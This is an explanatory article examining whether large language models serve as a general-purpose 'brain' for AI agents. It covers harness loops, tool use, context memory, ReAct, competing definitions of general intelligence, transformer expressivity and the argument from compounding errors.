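# Are large language models a general-purpose brain for AI agents?

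## How a language model becomes an agent, and the claim that it is the agent's "brain"

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing an environment and acting on it. Most agents that companies have released since 2023 use a large language model (LLM), the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make decisions. The same model can fix a bug, search the web or add up a folder of invoices, depending on the instructions and tools that engineers connect to it. Engineers often call the model the agent's "brain". The word partly describes the model's place in the software, but calling it a brain is also a claim about what the model can do. Judging that claim requires knowing how the software works.

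### The model

An LLM is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. These pieces, called tokens, are words or fragments of words that the software represents as whole numbers. Given a stretch of tokens, the network calculates a probability for each token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the calculation again. An LLM produces all its output this way, including the commands an agent issues.

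The predictions depend on the model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each node in the network affects the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set these weights. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Post-training then refines the model with more carefully selected examples and with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from people's ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. After that, the weights normally stay fixed, whatever a user types.

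A reasoning model is an LLM that developers have trained by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before it answers or acts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then defended the answer line by line. A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues and chose coffee. Both models predict tokens, but the reasoning model's list became part of the text from which it predicted its answer, so a poor first guess had less effect on the answer. The extra text takes computing time and is sometimes irrelevant or repetitive.

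### From text to action

Text by itself changes nothing on a computer, so to make a model act, engineers surround it with ordinary software called a harness, or scaffolding. They also give the model a list of tools the harness can run, with each tool's name, description and arguments. Bolin (2026), who works on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, printed its tool list in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. One tool, `shell`, takes an operating system command, a folder to run it in and a time limit. Others search the web or update a written plan.

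The model uses a tool by producing a tool call, which is structured text containing the tool's name and arguments. The harness detects the call, runs it, adds the output to the end of the text so far and sends all of it back to the model. According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, "the model never runs anything on its own". The model receives a description of the tool beforehand and the result afterwards, but not the tool's code.

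Suppose someone starts an agent in a folder of business records and asks it to total the overdue invoices. The harness assembles the first input from its standing instructions, the list of tools, the folder's name and the request.

That input doesn't show what the folder contains, so the model first outputs a call such as `{"name": "shell", "arguments": {"command": "ls invoices"}}`, where `ls` lists files. The harness passes the command to the operating system and appends the result, twelve file names from `inv-201.txt` to `inv-212.txt`.

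The file names don't include amounts or dates, so in the second turn the model requests the contents of `inv-201.txt`. The harness returns four lines giving a customer, an amount of 480.00, a due date of 3 November 2026 and the status "unpaid".

Now that the layout is in its input, the model writes a short Python program as its third output instead of requesting the other eleven files one by one. The program opens every file, keeps the unpaid invoices whose due date has passed and adds up their amounts. It reads today's date from the computer's clock, since the model's weights cannot contain it. The harness runs the program and returns an error message because the comma in `1,250.00` prevents Python from converting it into a number.

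That message is now at the end of the text, and the model's fourth output is a corrected program that strips out commas. The harness runs it and returns three overdue invoices, of 480.00, 1,250.00 and 700.00, totaling 2,430.00. The model's fifth output is a sentence giving the user the total. It contains no tool call, so the harness displays it and stops.

No programmer wrote down the order of those steps. The harness contains nothing about invoices, and the model recovered from the comma by predicting what should follow an error message. That is the main reason people call the model a "brain". But the loop stops when the model stops producing tool calls, whether or not the task is done. If one customer's file had read "open" instead of "unpaid", the program would have skipped it without any error, and the user would have received a wrong total, stated just as confidently.

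The loop that does all this is very short. Valente (2026) built a research prototype named Ark and printed its full loop, 18 lines of Python, in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*. The code creates an empty record, then repeatedly gets the next tool request from the model, runs the tool and stores the result. It stops when the request is `finish` or the loop reaches a maximum number of rounds. Codex and OpenCode, a popular open-source agent, have the same basic design, a loop in which the model picks each next step. With a small OpenAI model, gpt-5.4-mini, Ark completed 8 of 10 programming tasks, averaging about seven tool calls each. Valente wrote the test for this evaluation and ran each task only once, so the result shows little more than that the design works. One of the two failures resembles the invoice that read "open". The agent renamed a function and updated the visible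 test but left the old name in one module, so the public tests passed and a hidden one failed.

While developing Ark, Valente first used two freely downloadable Qwen models, which did poorly, especially at keeping to the required reply format and producing usable edits. The commercial model gave steadier results, which suggests that much of an agent's ability lies in the model. But the code around the model also contributes. The loop makes up barely one percent of Ark's 1,471 lines, and the largest file repairs and checks the model's edits. Typically, an edit's content is right but its header miscounts the lines it changes, and the harness corrects the count so that the edit doesn't fail. Other parts confine the agent to a temporary copy of the project and require the user's approval before any change.

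UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides from 2026, divides each step an agent takes among three layers. The model chooses an action, the harness checks and routes it, and the operating system or an outside service carries it out. The slides also report a case in which engineers changed only the harness and kept the same model, and the score on a test of computer tasks rose from 52.8 to 66.5 out of 100.

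Developers no longer train the model in isolation from its harness. Anthropic publishes standard formats for common tools, such as those for running shell commands and editing files, and has trained its Claude models on thousands of successful runs that used these formats. Claude calls these tools more reliably and recovers from errors better than it does with custom tools for the same job, so a model's skill with tools comes partly from familiarity with particular ones.

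### Memory while the weights stay fixed

An LLM keeps nothing between requests, so the harness sends the entire history every time. This is why the model in the invoice task seemed to remember, at the fourth turn, what it had read at the second. If each step adds *k* tokens, the harness sends *k*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total over *n* steps. A hundred steps of 1,000 tokens each come to about five million. Providers reduce the computation by storing the calculations for the unchanged beginning of the text, which, Bolin explains, makes it grow linearly instead of quadratically. Codex therefore adds new material at the end where it can and avoids changing what came earlier.

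Storage of that kind does not help with the other limit, the context window, which is the maximum amount of text the model can take into account at once. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, a window of 200,000 tokens holds about 500 pages, and several newer Claude models accept a million tokens. An agent that opens large files and runs commands with long outputs can fill even a million-token window. The model may also perform worse before the window is full. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) describes "context rot", in which models retrieve information from their input less accurately as the input gets longer.

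Harnesses deal with this by discarding text. Ark keeps the four most recent steps and an automatic list of the files it has read and the searches it has run. Once a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a process called compaction. In an early version, the model wrote a summary when the user typed a command. Codex now compacts automatically, and the replacement includes an encrypted item that Bolin says preserves "the model's latent understanding" of what came before. Some agents also hand a subtask to a second copy of the model with an empty history, so that only its final answer enters the main conversation.

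A summary leaves out details. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* warns developers that compaction may drop specific instructions from early in a conversation, and recommends putting lasting rules in a notes file, which the harness inserts into every request. Such files can hold a project's conventions, its test commands or corrections the user would otherwise have to repeat. They persist between sessions because they are stored on disk.

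For larger stores an agent needs some way of finding the right note. The usual method turns each stored item into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, does the same with the current question, and retrieves the items whose numbers lie closest. Closeness of meaning need not be the only test. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents*, summarise the common approach as choosing the memory *m* that, for a question *q*, has the highest value of

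α · recency(*q*, *m*) + β · relevance(*q*, *m*) + γ · importance(*m*),

where the designer sets the three weightings α, β and γ. A high α favours what happened lately, a high γ favours what matters whenever it happened.

Notes, summaries and searchable stores change the model's input but leave the model itself unchanged. If the user asks for the same total next month in a new session, the agent may make the same mistake with the comma unless someone or something has saved a note about it, the harness loads the note, and the model uses it. A bookkeeper who had made the mistake once would not need any of this. Another consequence, according to the UT Austin slides, is that an agent starting a new session will often dismiss the existing code as a mess and promise to clean it up, even though the same agent wrote it.

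### Where the word "brain" comes from

The loop goes back to ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting" (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). In the standard description of an agent, at each time *t* it receives an observation *o*ₜ and selects an action *a*ₜ based on its context *c*ₜ, the sequence of all observations and actions so far. *ReAct* enlarges the set of possible actions *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An action in *L* is a "thought", a sentence such as a plan or a note on progress. It has no effect on the environment and brings back no observation. It influences the agent only by being added to the context, so that *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, thought).

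ReAct tested its method on PaLM-540B, a Google model, without changing the model's weights, and put between one and six worked examples in its input. The method beat systems trained specially for such tasks on thousands of examples or more, by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a household game played in text, and by 10 on WebShop, a simulated online store. It did less well on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, answering 27.4 percent correctly. The same model answered 29.4 percent correctly when it reasoned step by step without access to Wikipedia, and the best specialised system reached 67.5 percent.

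Yao and colleagues then read a sample of the answers to see what had gone wrong. Invented facts caused 56 percent of the failures of the model that only reasoned, but none of the failures of ReAct, which also had contact with the outside world. Reasoning errors caused 47 percent of ReAct's failures, compared with 16 percent of the other model's. A frequent error of ReAct's was to repeat the same thoughts and actions in a loop.

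The written thoughts probably do not explain these successes. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the examples in the input and found that performance in tasks such as ALFWorld depended on how closely they resembled the test problems. Even replacing words with synonyms hurt the results. Neither interleaving thoughts with actions nor the content of the thoughts explained the performance. This finding concerns models steered by a few examples, so it cannot be assumed to hold for models that developers have since trained to use tools directly. But it does show that an agent can produce sensible-looking reasoning and succeed in the loop for reasons that have little to do with that reasoning.

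In June 2023 Lilian Weng, then a researcher at OpenAI, published a widely read blog post that set out the arrangement as a general design, in which the LLM "functions as the agent's brain" and is complemented by planning, memory and tool use. Weng also called the LLM a potentially "powerful general problem solver". She drew inspiration from demonstrations such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI, early programs that let a model write its own list of tasks towards a goal and work through it.

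The post gives some reasons to be cautious about its own metaphor. In LLM+P, one of the methods it covers, a conventional program does the planning. The model only translates the problem into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and translates the solution back into English. In another experiment Weng describes, researchers gave a model a calculator, but the calculator was of little use because the model could not reliably extract the right numbers from a problem stated in words.

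In September 2023, *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (Xi, Chen and colleagues) extended the brain metaphor by dividing an agent into three parts. Perception converts text, images and sound into a form the model can process. The brain, which is mainly an LLM, stores knowledge and makes decisions. Action carries out those decisions through text, tools or a robot's body. In the paper's illustration, a person asks whether it will rain, the brain combines the current weather with a forecast from the internet, and the agent hands over an umbrella.

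Xi and colleagues give the LLM the central place because they find some evidence in it of four properties that earlier researchers had expected of agents. An agent should act without step-by-step instructions, respond to changes, take the initiative towards a goal, and communicate with others. They concede that taking the initiative looks strange in a system that predicts the next token, and they note that some researchers think such a system cannot act intentionally. Others reply that a model sometimes has to partly represent what a person believes and wants in order to predict what that person will write next, and that this representation can then guide the model's output.

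The anatomy differs importantly from working agents in where it places memory. Xi and colleagues put memory inside the brain, which keeps records of past actions and updates its knowledge for later use. In Codex or Ark, the harness keeps the records and the model never updates. Xi and colleagues explain that retraining the model after each experience is impractical because it takes new data and a lot of time and computing power, and can cause "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of things the model had learned before. Their "brain" is therefore a model plus a good deal of storage and software, while many later writers use the word for the model alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses it, in quotation marks, for the model at the centre of a diagram of an agent, surrounded by its tools.

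### Three claims in one word

To call an LLM a general-purpose brain is to make at least three claims, and each can be true while another is false.

The most modest version of the claim is that one model, with its weights unchanged, can control any agent, given the right tools and instructions. ReAct offered early support, since a single frozen model answered questions, checked facts, played a household game and shopped. Existing products do not follow the idea strictly. Codex uses a specialised model to assess the risk of certain actions, and OpenCode assigns different roles to different models. Xi and colleagues also point out that this kind of controller is slower, because it must put every action into words before anything happens. The claim is fairly weak if it only means that an LLM can be installed as the controller, because eighteen lines of Python will do that with almost any LLM,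 including the Qwen models that performed so poorly in Ark.

A stronger claim, about competence, is that the model itself reasons and plans well in any domain. Almost every published result for an agent measures a model and a harness together, so a high score supports this claim only to the extent that somebody has separated the two. An agent built on LLM+P may produce excellent plans, but they are evidence that the planning program plans well. When Ark's harness corrects a faulty header, the finished edit looks better than what the model wrote. Competence in "any domain" is also hard to establish, because a model trained on much of the internet has already seen examples from a great many domains, and the Brittle Foundations result shows how easily resemblance to a known example passes for reasoning.

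The most ambitious claim is that the resulting system is generally intelligent. This claim is about the whole agent, so the model's competence neither guarantees it nor is required for it. An agent whose model plans badly might still qualify if the harness supplied a planner and used it at the right moments. Even a model that planned well everywhere might not make its agent generally intelligent, if general intelligence requires lasting learning and a folder of notes is a poor substitute for it. Whether an agent qualifies depends largely on how general intelligence is defined, and researchers don't agree on a definition.

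## What counts as general reasoning, planning and tool use

A language model that answers a hard question correctly may have worked the answer out, or it may have recalled it from its training data. The answer looks the same either way, so a test of reasoning has to rule out recall.

### New problems and familiar ones

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "on-the-spot reasoning" for problems that nobody can solve purely from learned habits. One of its examples tests planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting point to a goal. A traveller has 14 days to spend 4 days in London, 5 in Bucharest and 7 in Reykjavik, and must meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. London has direct flights to both other cities, but there are none between Bucharest and Reykjavik, so London has to come in the middle. Bucharest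 has to come last because of the friend's dates. The stays add up to 16 days, so they fit only if each flight day counts for two cities: Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10, and Bucharest on days 10 to 14. Someone who had already seen the puzzle might give the same itinerary from memory, which wouldn't be on-the-spot reasoning.

A system can perform well on a task by recall. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes a program that stores situations from a video game, each with a suitable action, and responds to a new situation with the action stored for the closest match. With enough stored situations, it could master any video game, but it would have learned nothing useful elsewhere. Developers can also do the reasoning in advance. If an engineer solves one type of IQ-test question and writes the solution as a program, the program's score reflects the engineer's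 intelligence.

The most direct safeguard is a task that nobody had published when the model was trained. Chollet's stricter standard also requires that the developers not know the tasks beforehand, because they could prepare the system for that type of task. New levels of a familiar video game fail this standard, as would the travel puzzle with different cities and dates.

Testers can also keep their questions private. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends hidden test sets with an independent audit, and warns that many of the best existing tests are fully public. Hiding the questions stops developers from training a model on those exact questions, but a developer who knows the format can still train it on thousands of similar ones.

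A third safeguard is to reword the problem without changing its structure. If a tester replaces the three cities with nonsense names and "flight" with an invented verb, the solution stays the same, and a system that works from the stated conditions should do as well as before. If its score falls sharply, it was relying on familiar words, much as the ReAct agents in the Brittle Foundations experiments did worse when synonyms appeared in their examples. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend rephrasing questions, because companies sometimes train on material very close to the tests. But a drop doesn't prove that the system was only remembering. Burnell and colleagues point out that a task's structure and format affect people's scores too, so the fair comparison is with people who attempt the renamed version.

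### Choosing, combining and making tools

Burnell and colleagues define tool use as the ability to use external objects, systems or resources in pursuit of a goal. This definition covers anything from listing the files in a folder to writing new software, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

The easiest form of tool use is choosing the right tool from a list and filling in its arguments, as the invoice agent did when it called `shell` with `ls invoices`. The model mostly has to match a need to a tool's description. Since Claude models do better with the standard tools they were trained on, a test using only those tools may partly measure recall.

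Combining tools requires planning. If some of the invoices were in yen, the agent would have to read each file, look up an exchange rate and pass both numbers to a calculation, in that order. With ten tools there are 100,000 sequences of five calls, even ignoring their arguments, so trial and error is impractical. An early mistake also carries through to the end, so a wrong exchange rate gives a wrong total without any error message.

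To make a tool, an agent has to notice that none of its existing tools does the job, decide what the missing tool should do, build it and check that it works. The invoice agent did a modest version of this when it wrote its Python program. That program could count as a new tool or just as a use of Python, but it is more clearly a tool if the agent saves it, describes it and runs it on next month's folder. An agent that can write and run programs isn't limited to the tools its engineers supplied, which is one reason coding agents matter so much to the claim that large language models are a general-purpose brain.

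### Five definitions of general intelligence

Definitions of general intelligence differ sharply over learning, as an imagined agent called Coder illustrates. Coder programs better than 95% of professional programmers and does most other mental work about as well as a typical person trained for it. It can learn from anything in its context window, but it keeps no notes, and when a session ends it loses everything it learned.

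The most abstract definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who wanted a measure for any machine, however unlike a person. They began with the informal idea of an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent, a rule for selecting the next action from everything that has happened so far, and Υ(π) (upsilon) is its intelligence. Each μ is an environment, such as a game, which takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments whose rules are computable, though they may involve chance, and whose rewards never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes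 it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of less than a millionth.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A trivial program that records which actions brought rewards and usually repeats the best one scores higher. A version that considers the last two steps scores higher still, because it can learn patterns such as rewards that come from alternating between two actions.

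Coder would presumably score far above Deep Blue, since it can spot a pattern in an unfamiliar game and write a program to exploit it. It would lose rewards wherever the useful history goes back beyond the current session, because it forgets earlier sessions. But it could probably relearn the pattern quickly in the simple environments that carry most of the weight. The formula has no pass mark, so it can't settle whether Coder is generally intelligent. Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can compute K in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) concedes that this makes it hard to build a practical test.

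Legg and Hutter base the weighting on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. Chollet objects to using a single scale for all environments. People are good at packing shapes in two dimensions, worse in three and helpless in four, so even human intelligence is general only within limits.

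Chollet therefore measures intelligence over a chosen range of tasks, in practice the ones that matter to people, and defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) illustrates the idea with children, whom adults tend to consider gifted for learning fast and less often for being "walking encyclopedias". In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

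I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)], summed over curricula C.

For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value someone places on reaching that level. A curriculum C is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. Generalisation difficulty, GD, is the share of the solution, from 0 to 1, that remains to be found given what the system contained at the start and the simplest behaviour that worked in training. Priors, P, are the share of the solution already in the system at the start, and experience, E, is the relevant new information it receives during training.

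Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge, P = 0.1, and reach the same skill on a task where GD = 0.5. The first needs experience of 0.4, so its ratio is 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The second needs 0.9, so its ratio is 0.5/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5, and it counts as half as intelligent as the first on this task.

Coder's programming skill adds surprisingly little to its score under this definition, because its training on code gives it a high P for ordinary programming tasks and leaves GD close to zero. To score well, it would have to do something like learn an invented programming language from a short manual. Its forgetting doesn't affect its score in the formula as written, because Chollet simplifies by returning every system to its starting state before each new task. Extending the formula to lifelong learning, which Chollet says is possible, would lower Coder's score. *On a measure of intelligence*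 (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence can be reduced to learning efficiency, but grants that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence.

Shane Legg later helped write a definition that does measure systems against people. It appears in *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which places systems on a grid. One axis shows performance compared with adults who have the relevant skill, and the other shows whether the system reaches that level on a narrow task or across most non-physical tasks. The examples are the paper's classifications from 2023.

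| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile | Siri | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | none yet |
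| 5: Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | none yet |

As a programmer, Coder belongs at the Expert level in the narrow column. Its other work looks good enough for "Competent AGI", but Morris and colleagues also treat the ability to learn new skills as a prerequisite for generality. Coder meets that requirement if learning within one session is enough, but not if a skill has to last until the next day. Morris and colleagues also don't specify which tasks a test should contain, how many a system must pass or whether any are required, so their grid isn't enough to decide whether Coder is "Competent AGI".

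Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, criticise the grid for having only two columns and propose five degrees of generality instead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that the choice of tests and any later revisions remain tied to a laboratory that builds the systems being judged.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI much more specifically, as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They measure this by adapting the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from statistical analysis of a century of tests. Each of ten domains is worth 10 points, and an AI that scores 100 counts as AGI.

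| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These models are old by now, although *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relies on the same table. The zeros for memory storage come from tasks such as recalling an address from earlier in the day or formatting a balance sheet to a standard agreed that week. Coder would get a zero there too, so it could never score more than 90. Programming also isn't one of the ten domains, so Coder is not an AGI by this definition.

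But Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a total as high as 90 out of 100 would conceal a kind of amnesia in such a system. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions should be called AGI at all, and objects to the equal weights. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the arithmetic mean. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, Coder's single zero would reduce its total to zero. Instead of a total, Burnell and colleagues propose a profile of ten faculties, each compared with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Coder's profile would presumably dip sharply at learning and memory.

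OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by its output, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Coder fails this test because it only matches a typical worker. A better version could pass without a better memory, however, if managers could divide most paid work into jobs short enough for one session. Morris and colleagues object that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no clear market price, and that legal or social obstacles can prevent a capable system from earning anything. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being intelligent.

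OpenAI has described AGI in different ways. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to systems that are "generally smarter than humans", a description not tied to paid work. The principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 put less emphasis on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

### Whether a tool's work counts as the system's own

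The verdicts on Coder could change again if engineers gave it a notes file, a search engine or a planning program. Whether they should change depends on how we assign credit for a tool's work.

An accountant who uses a calculator is still doing the accounts, because the accountant decides which figures to add, enters them correctly and notices when a result is absurd. A calculator is no use without those skills, as researchers found when they gave one to a model that could not reliably extract the numbers from a word problem. Burnell and colleagues favour judging the whole system, including its tools, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work inside, the parts may be impossible to separate, and a score for the model alone would be a poor guide to what users get. They also note that the human brain is itself made up of interconnected modules, and people don't exclude any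 of them when judging someone's intelligence.

Suppose someone with no medical training takes a medical exam by reading each question to a doctor over the phone and repeating the answers. The score will be excellent, but it won't measure the candidate's knowledge of medicine. Morris and colleagues apply similar reasoning to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service that can handle an enormous range of tasks by passing them to human workers. They classify it as "No AI". Burnell and colleagues also acknowledge that a test of historical knowledge no longer measures a system's memory if the system searches the internet during the test.

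The two cases differ in how much of the problem is left to the person. One way to test this is to give the same tool to someone less able. A bad accountant with a good calculator still produces bad accounts, whereas almost anyone can read questions to a doctor. LLM+P falls somewhere in between, because the model doesn't find the plan but still needs skill to translate the problem for the planning program.

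An agent deserves more credit for using tools it made than for using tools it was given. Under Chollet's argument about the engineer, credit for a program goes to whoever worked out the solution, so an agent that devises its own planner can reasonably be credited with the resulting plans. The case is weaker if the agent reproduced a textbook algorithm that appeared many times in its training data, although it still had to recognise that the algorithm was needed.

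Burnell and colleagues recommend that when AI systems are compared with people, the human participants get the same tools as the AI. Morris and colleagues say the choice of tools depends on the task, and suggest that it may be fair to compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids.

How to count tools also depends on the claim being made. An outside planner's work can support a claim about the whole agent, but not one about the model alone. If one judges the whole system, as Burnell and colleagues suggest, Coder with a notes file would count as retaining something. Hendrycks and colleagues set a stricter standard. They regard long inputs and searchable stores as "capability contortions", in which one strength compensates for a missing ability, and suggest that real long-term memory might need a component that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience.

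## What theory says a model in a loop can and cannot do

Almost every LLM is a transformer, a neural network that passes text through a fixed series of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once but needs the previous layer's results, so the number of layers limits how many calculations can follow one another before the model produces the next token. A model with 100 layers does 100 rounds of calculation whether the question is easy or hard, and a longer question only adds parallel work within each round.

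### One pass, or many written steps

A person given five numbered cups in a row and a long list of pairs to swap would find the final arrangement by following the swaps one at a time. A transformer that has to answer immediately must combine many swaps at once, and complexity theorists believe that no fixed number of layers is enough to do this for lists of every length.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on the pair's earlier proof that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve at every input length. If standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, TC⁰ excludes both the cup problem and the problem of deciding whether a chain of one-way flights leads from one city to another. Such a transformer can still handle short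 lists of swaps or small maps.

Writing lifts the limit. If the model writes down the new arrangement after every swap, each pass has only one swap to apply, and the number of calculations in sequence grows with the length of the text. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from different amounts of writing, under the same conjectures:

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can compute |
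|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log *n* | slightly more at best, and still not the flight problem |
| about *n* | anything a machine with finitely many internal states can, including the cups |
| *n*², *n*³ or any other polynomial | exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Their proof uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite set of internal states that reads and writes one symbol at a time on an unlimited tape. They construct a transformer that writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The text doesn't contain the tape, so to read the current square, the transformer adds up all the past moves to find the machine's position, then looks up the most recent token recording a symbol written there.

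Merrill and Sabharwal chose this transformer's weights by hand and slightly changed the standard design. They caution that a real model may not learn to use written steps well through training. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of later results, similarly reports that essentially all known results put transformers without written steps inside TC⁰, and that unlimited written steps let them simulate any Turing machine.

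Real models also do much better when they can write out intermediate steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked models to look up a number for each word in a list and add the numbers. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four words when it had to answer without writing out steps, but DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. Adding up a list lies within TC⁰, so a single pass could do it in principle, but DeepSeek-V3's training hadn't produced weights that did.

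### Universality, and why it is cheap

A real model also has a limited context window. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, points out that a deterministic model with such a limit can receive only finitely many inputs, so it is equivalent to a machine with finitely many states. Some algorithms need more memory than any such machine has. Schuurmans got around the limit by connecting Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, to an external memory, without changing the model's weights.

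The memory stores values under names, and one entry holds the next prompt. In each cycle, a short program fetches that prompt, replaces any names in it with their stored values and sends it to the model. The program then searches the model's reply for new values to store, including which prompt to use next. This is similar to the loop in Codex or Ark.

With this loop, Schuurmans simulated a universal Turing machine, which can run any program on its tape. The machine has 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1. In state A, for example, it leaves the symbol unchanged and moves right, then goes to state B if it read a 0 or stays in A if it read a 1. Each state has its own prompt containing its rules, and the model has to output the line that applies. One state does the same thing whatever it reads, which leaves 29 cases. Schuurmans tested all 29, and the model got every one right. Since the model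 always gives the same output for the same input, that was enough to prove that the system can run any algorithm, given unlimited memory.

The result is very little evidence of the model's intelligence, because a printed table with 29 lines could replace the model. Schuurmans described the model's behaviour as "brittle" and couldn't get it to follow "if, then, else" instructions reliably. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) later proved that an LLM can be computationally universal without external memory if it can write an unlimited amount of text. A coding agent can achieve universality more easily by running Python, though only within the limits of its disk space.

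Universality means that for every computable task, some program exists that would make the system perform it. Someone still has to find that program, and a trained model may not be able to. The usual method for adding two long numbers is short and appears in many textbooks. Yet *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and other models of that generation fell well short of perfect accuracy as the numbers got longer, and most already made mistakes noticeably often at 20 digits. Misaligned digits and mishandled carries explained 88 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors and 63 percent of GPT-5's. Only a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did better, because it usually wrote a short Python script.

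### The argument from accumulating errors

Even a model that knows the right procedure has to carry it out without a slip. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and, at the time, at Meta, has argued that this dooms any system that produces one token after another. In *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slides for a lecture at Harvard, each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

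P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

LeCun describes the problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The same formula applies to an agent's steps. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, a run of 100 steps succeeds about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a run of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, as LeCun (2025) states on a later version of the slide, and that nothing corrects them. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether those assumptions hold for the systems people actually run.

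Agents repair some errors, as the invoice agent did when it read an error message and removed the comma that had caused it. If an agent catches and fixes nine errors in ten, its rate of lasting errors falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent per step, and it completes 100 steps successfully about 90 percent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰). At 1,000 steps, success is back down to 37 percent. Repair at this constant rate lets the agent handle tasks ten times longer, but its chance of success still falls exponentially with task length.

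The rate of repair may not stay constant either. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models judge individual steps in records of agents' work, and found that they were much worse at locating the first error in the longest records. Some errors also produce no visible sign, as when the agent's program would have skipped the invoice marked "open".

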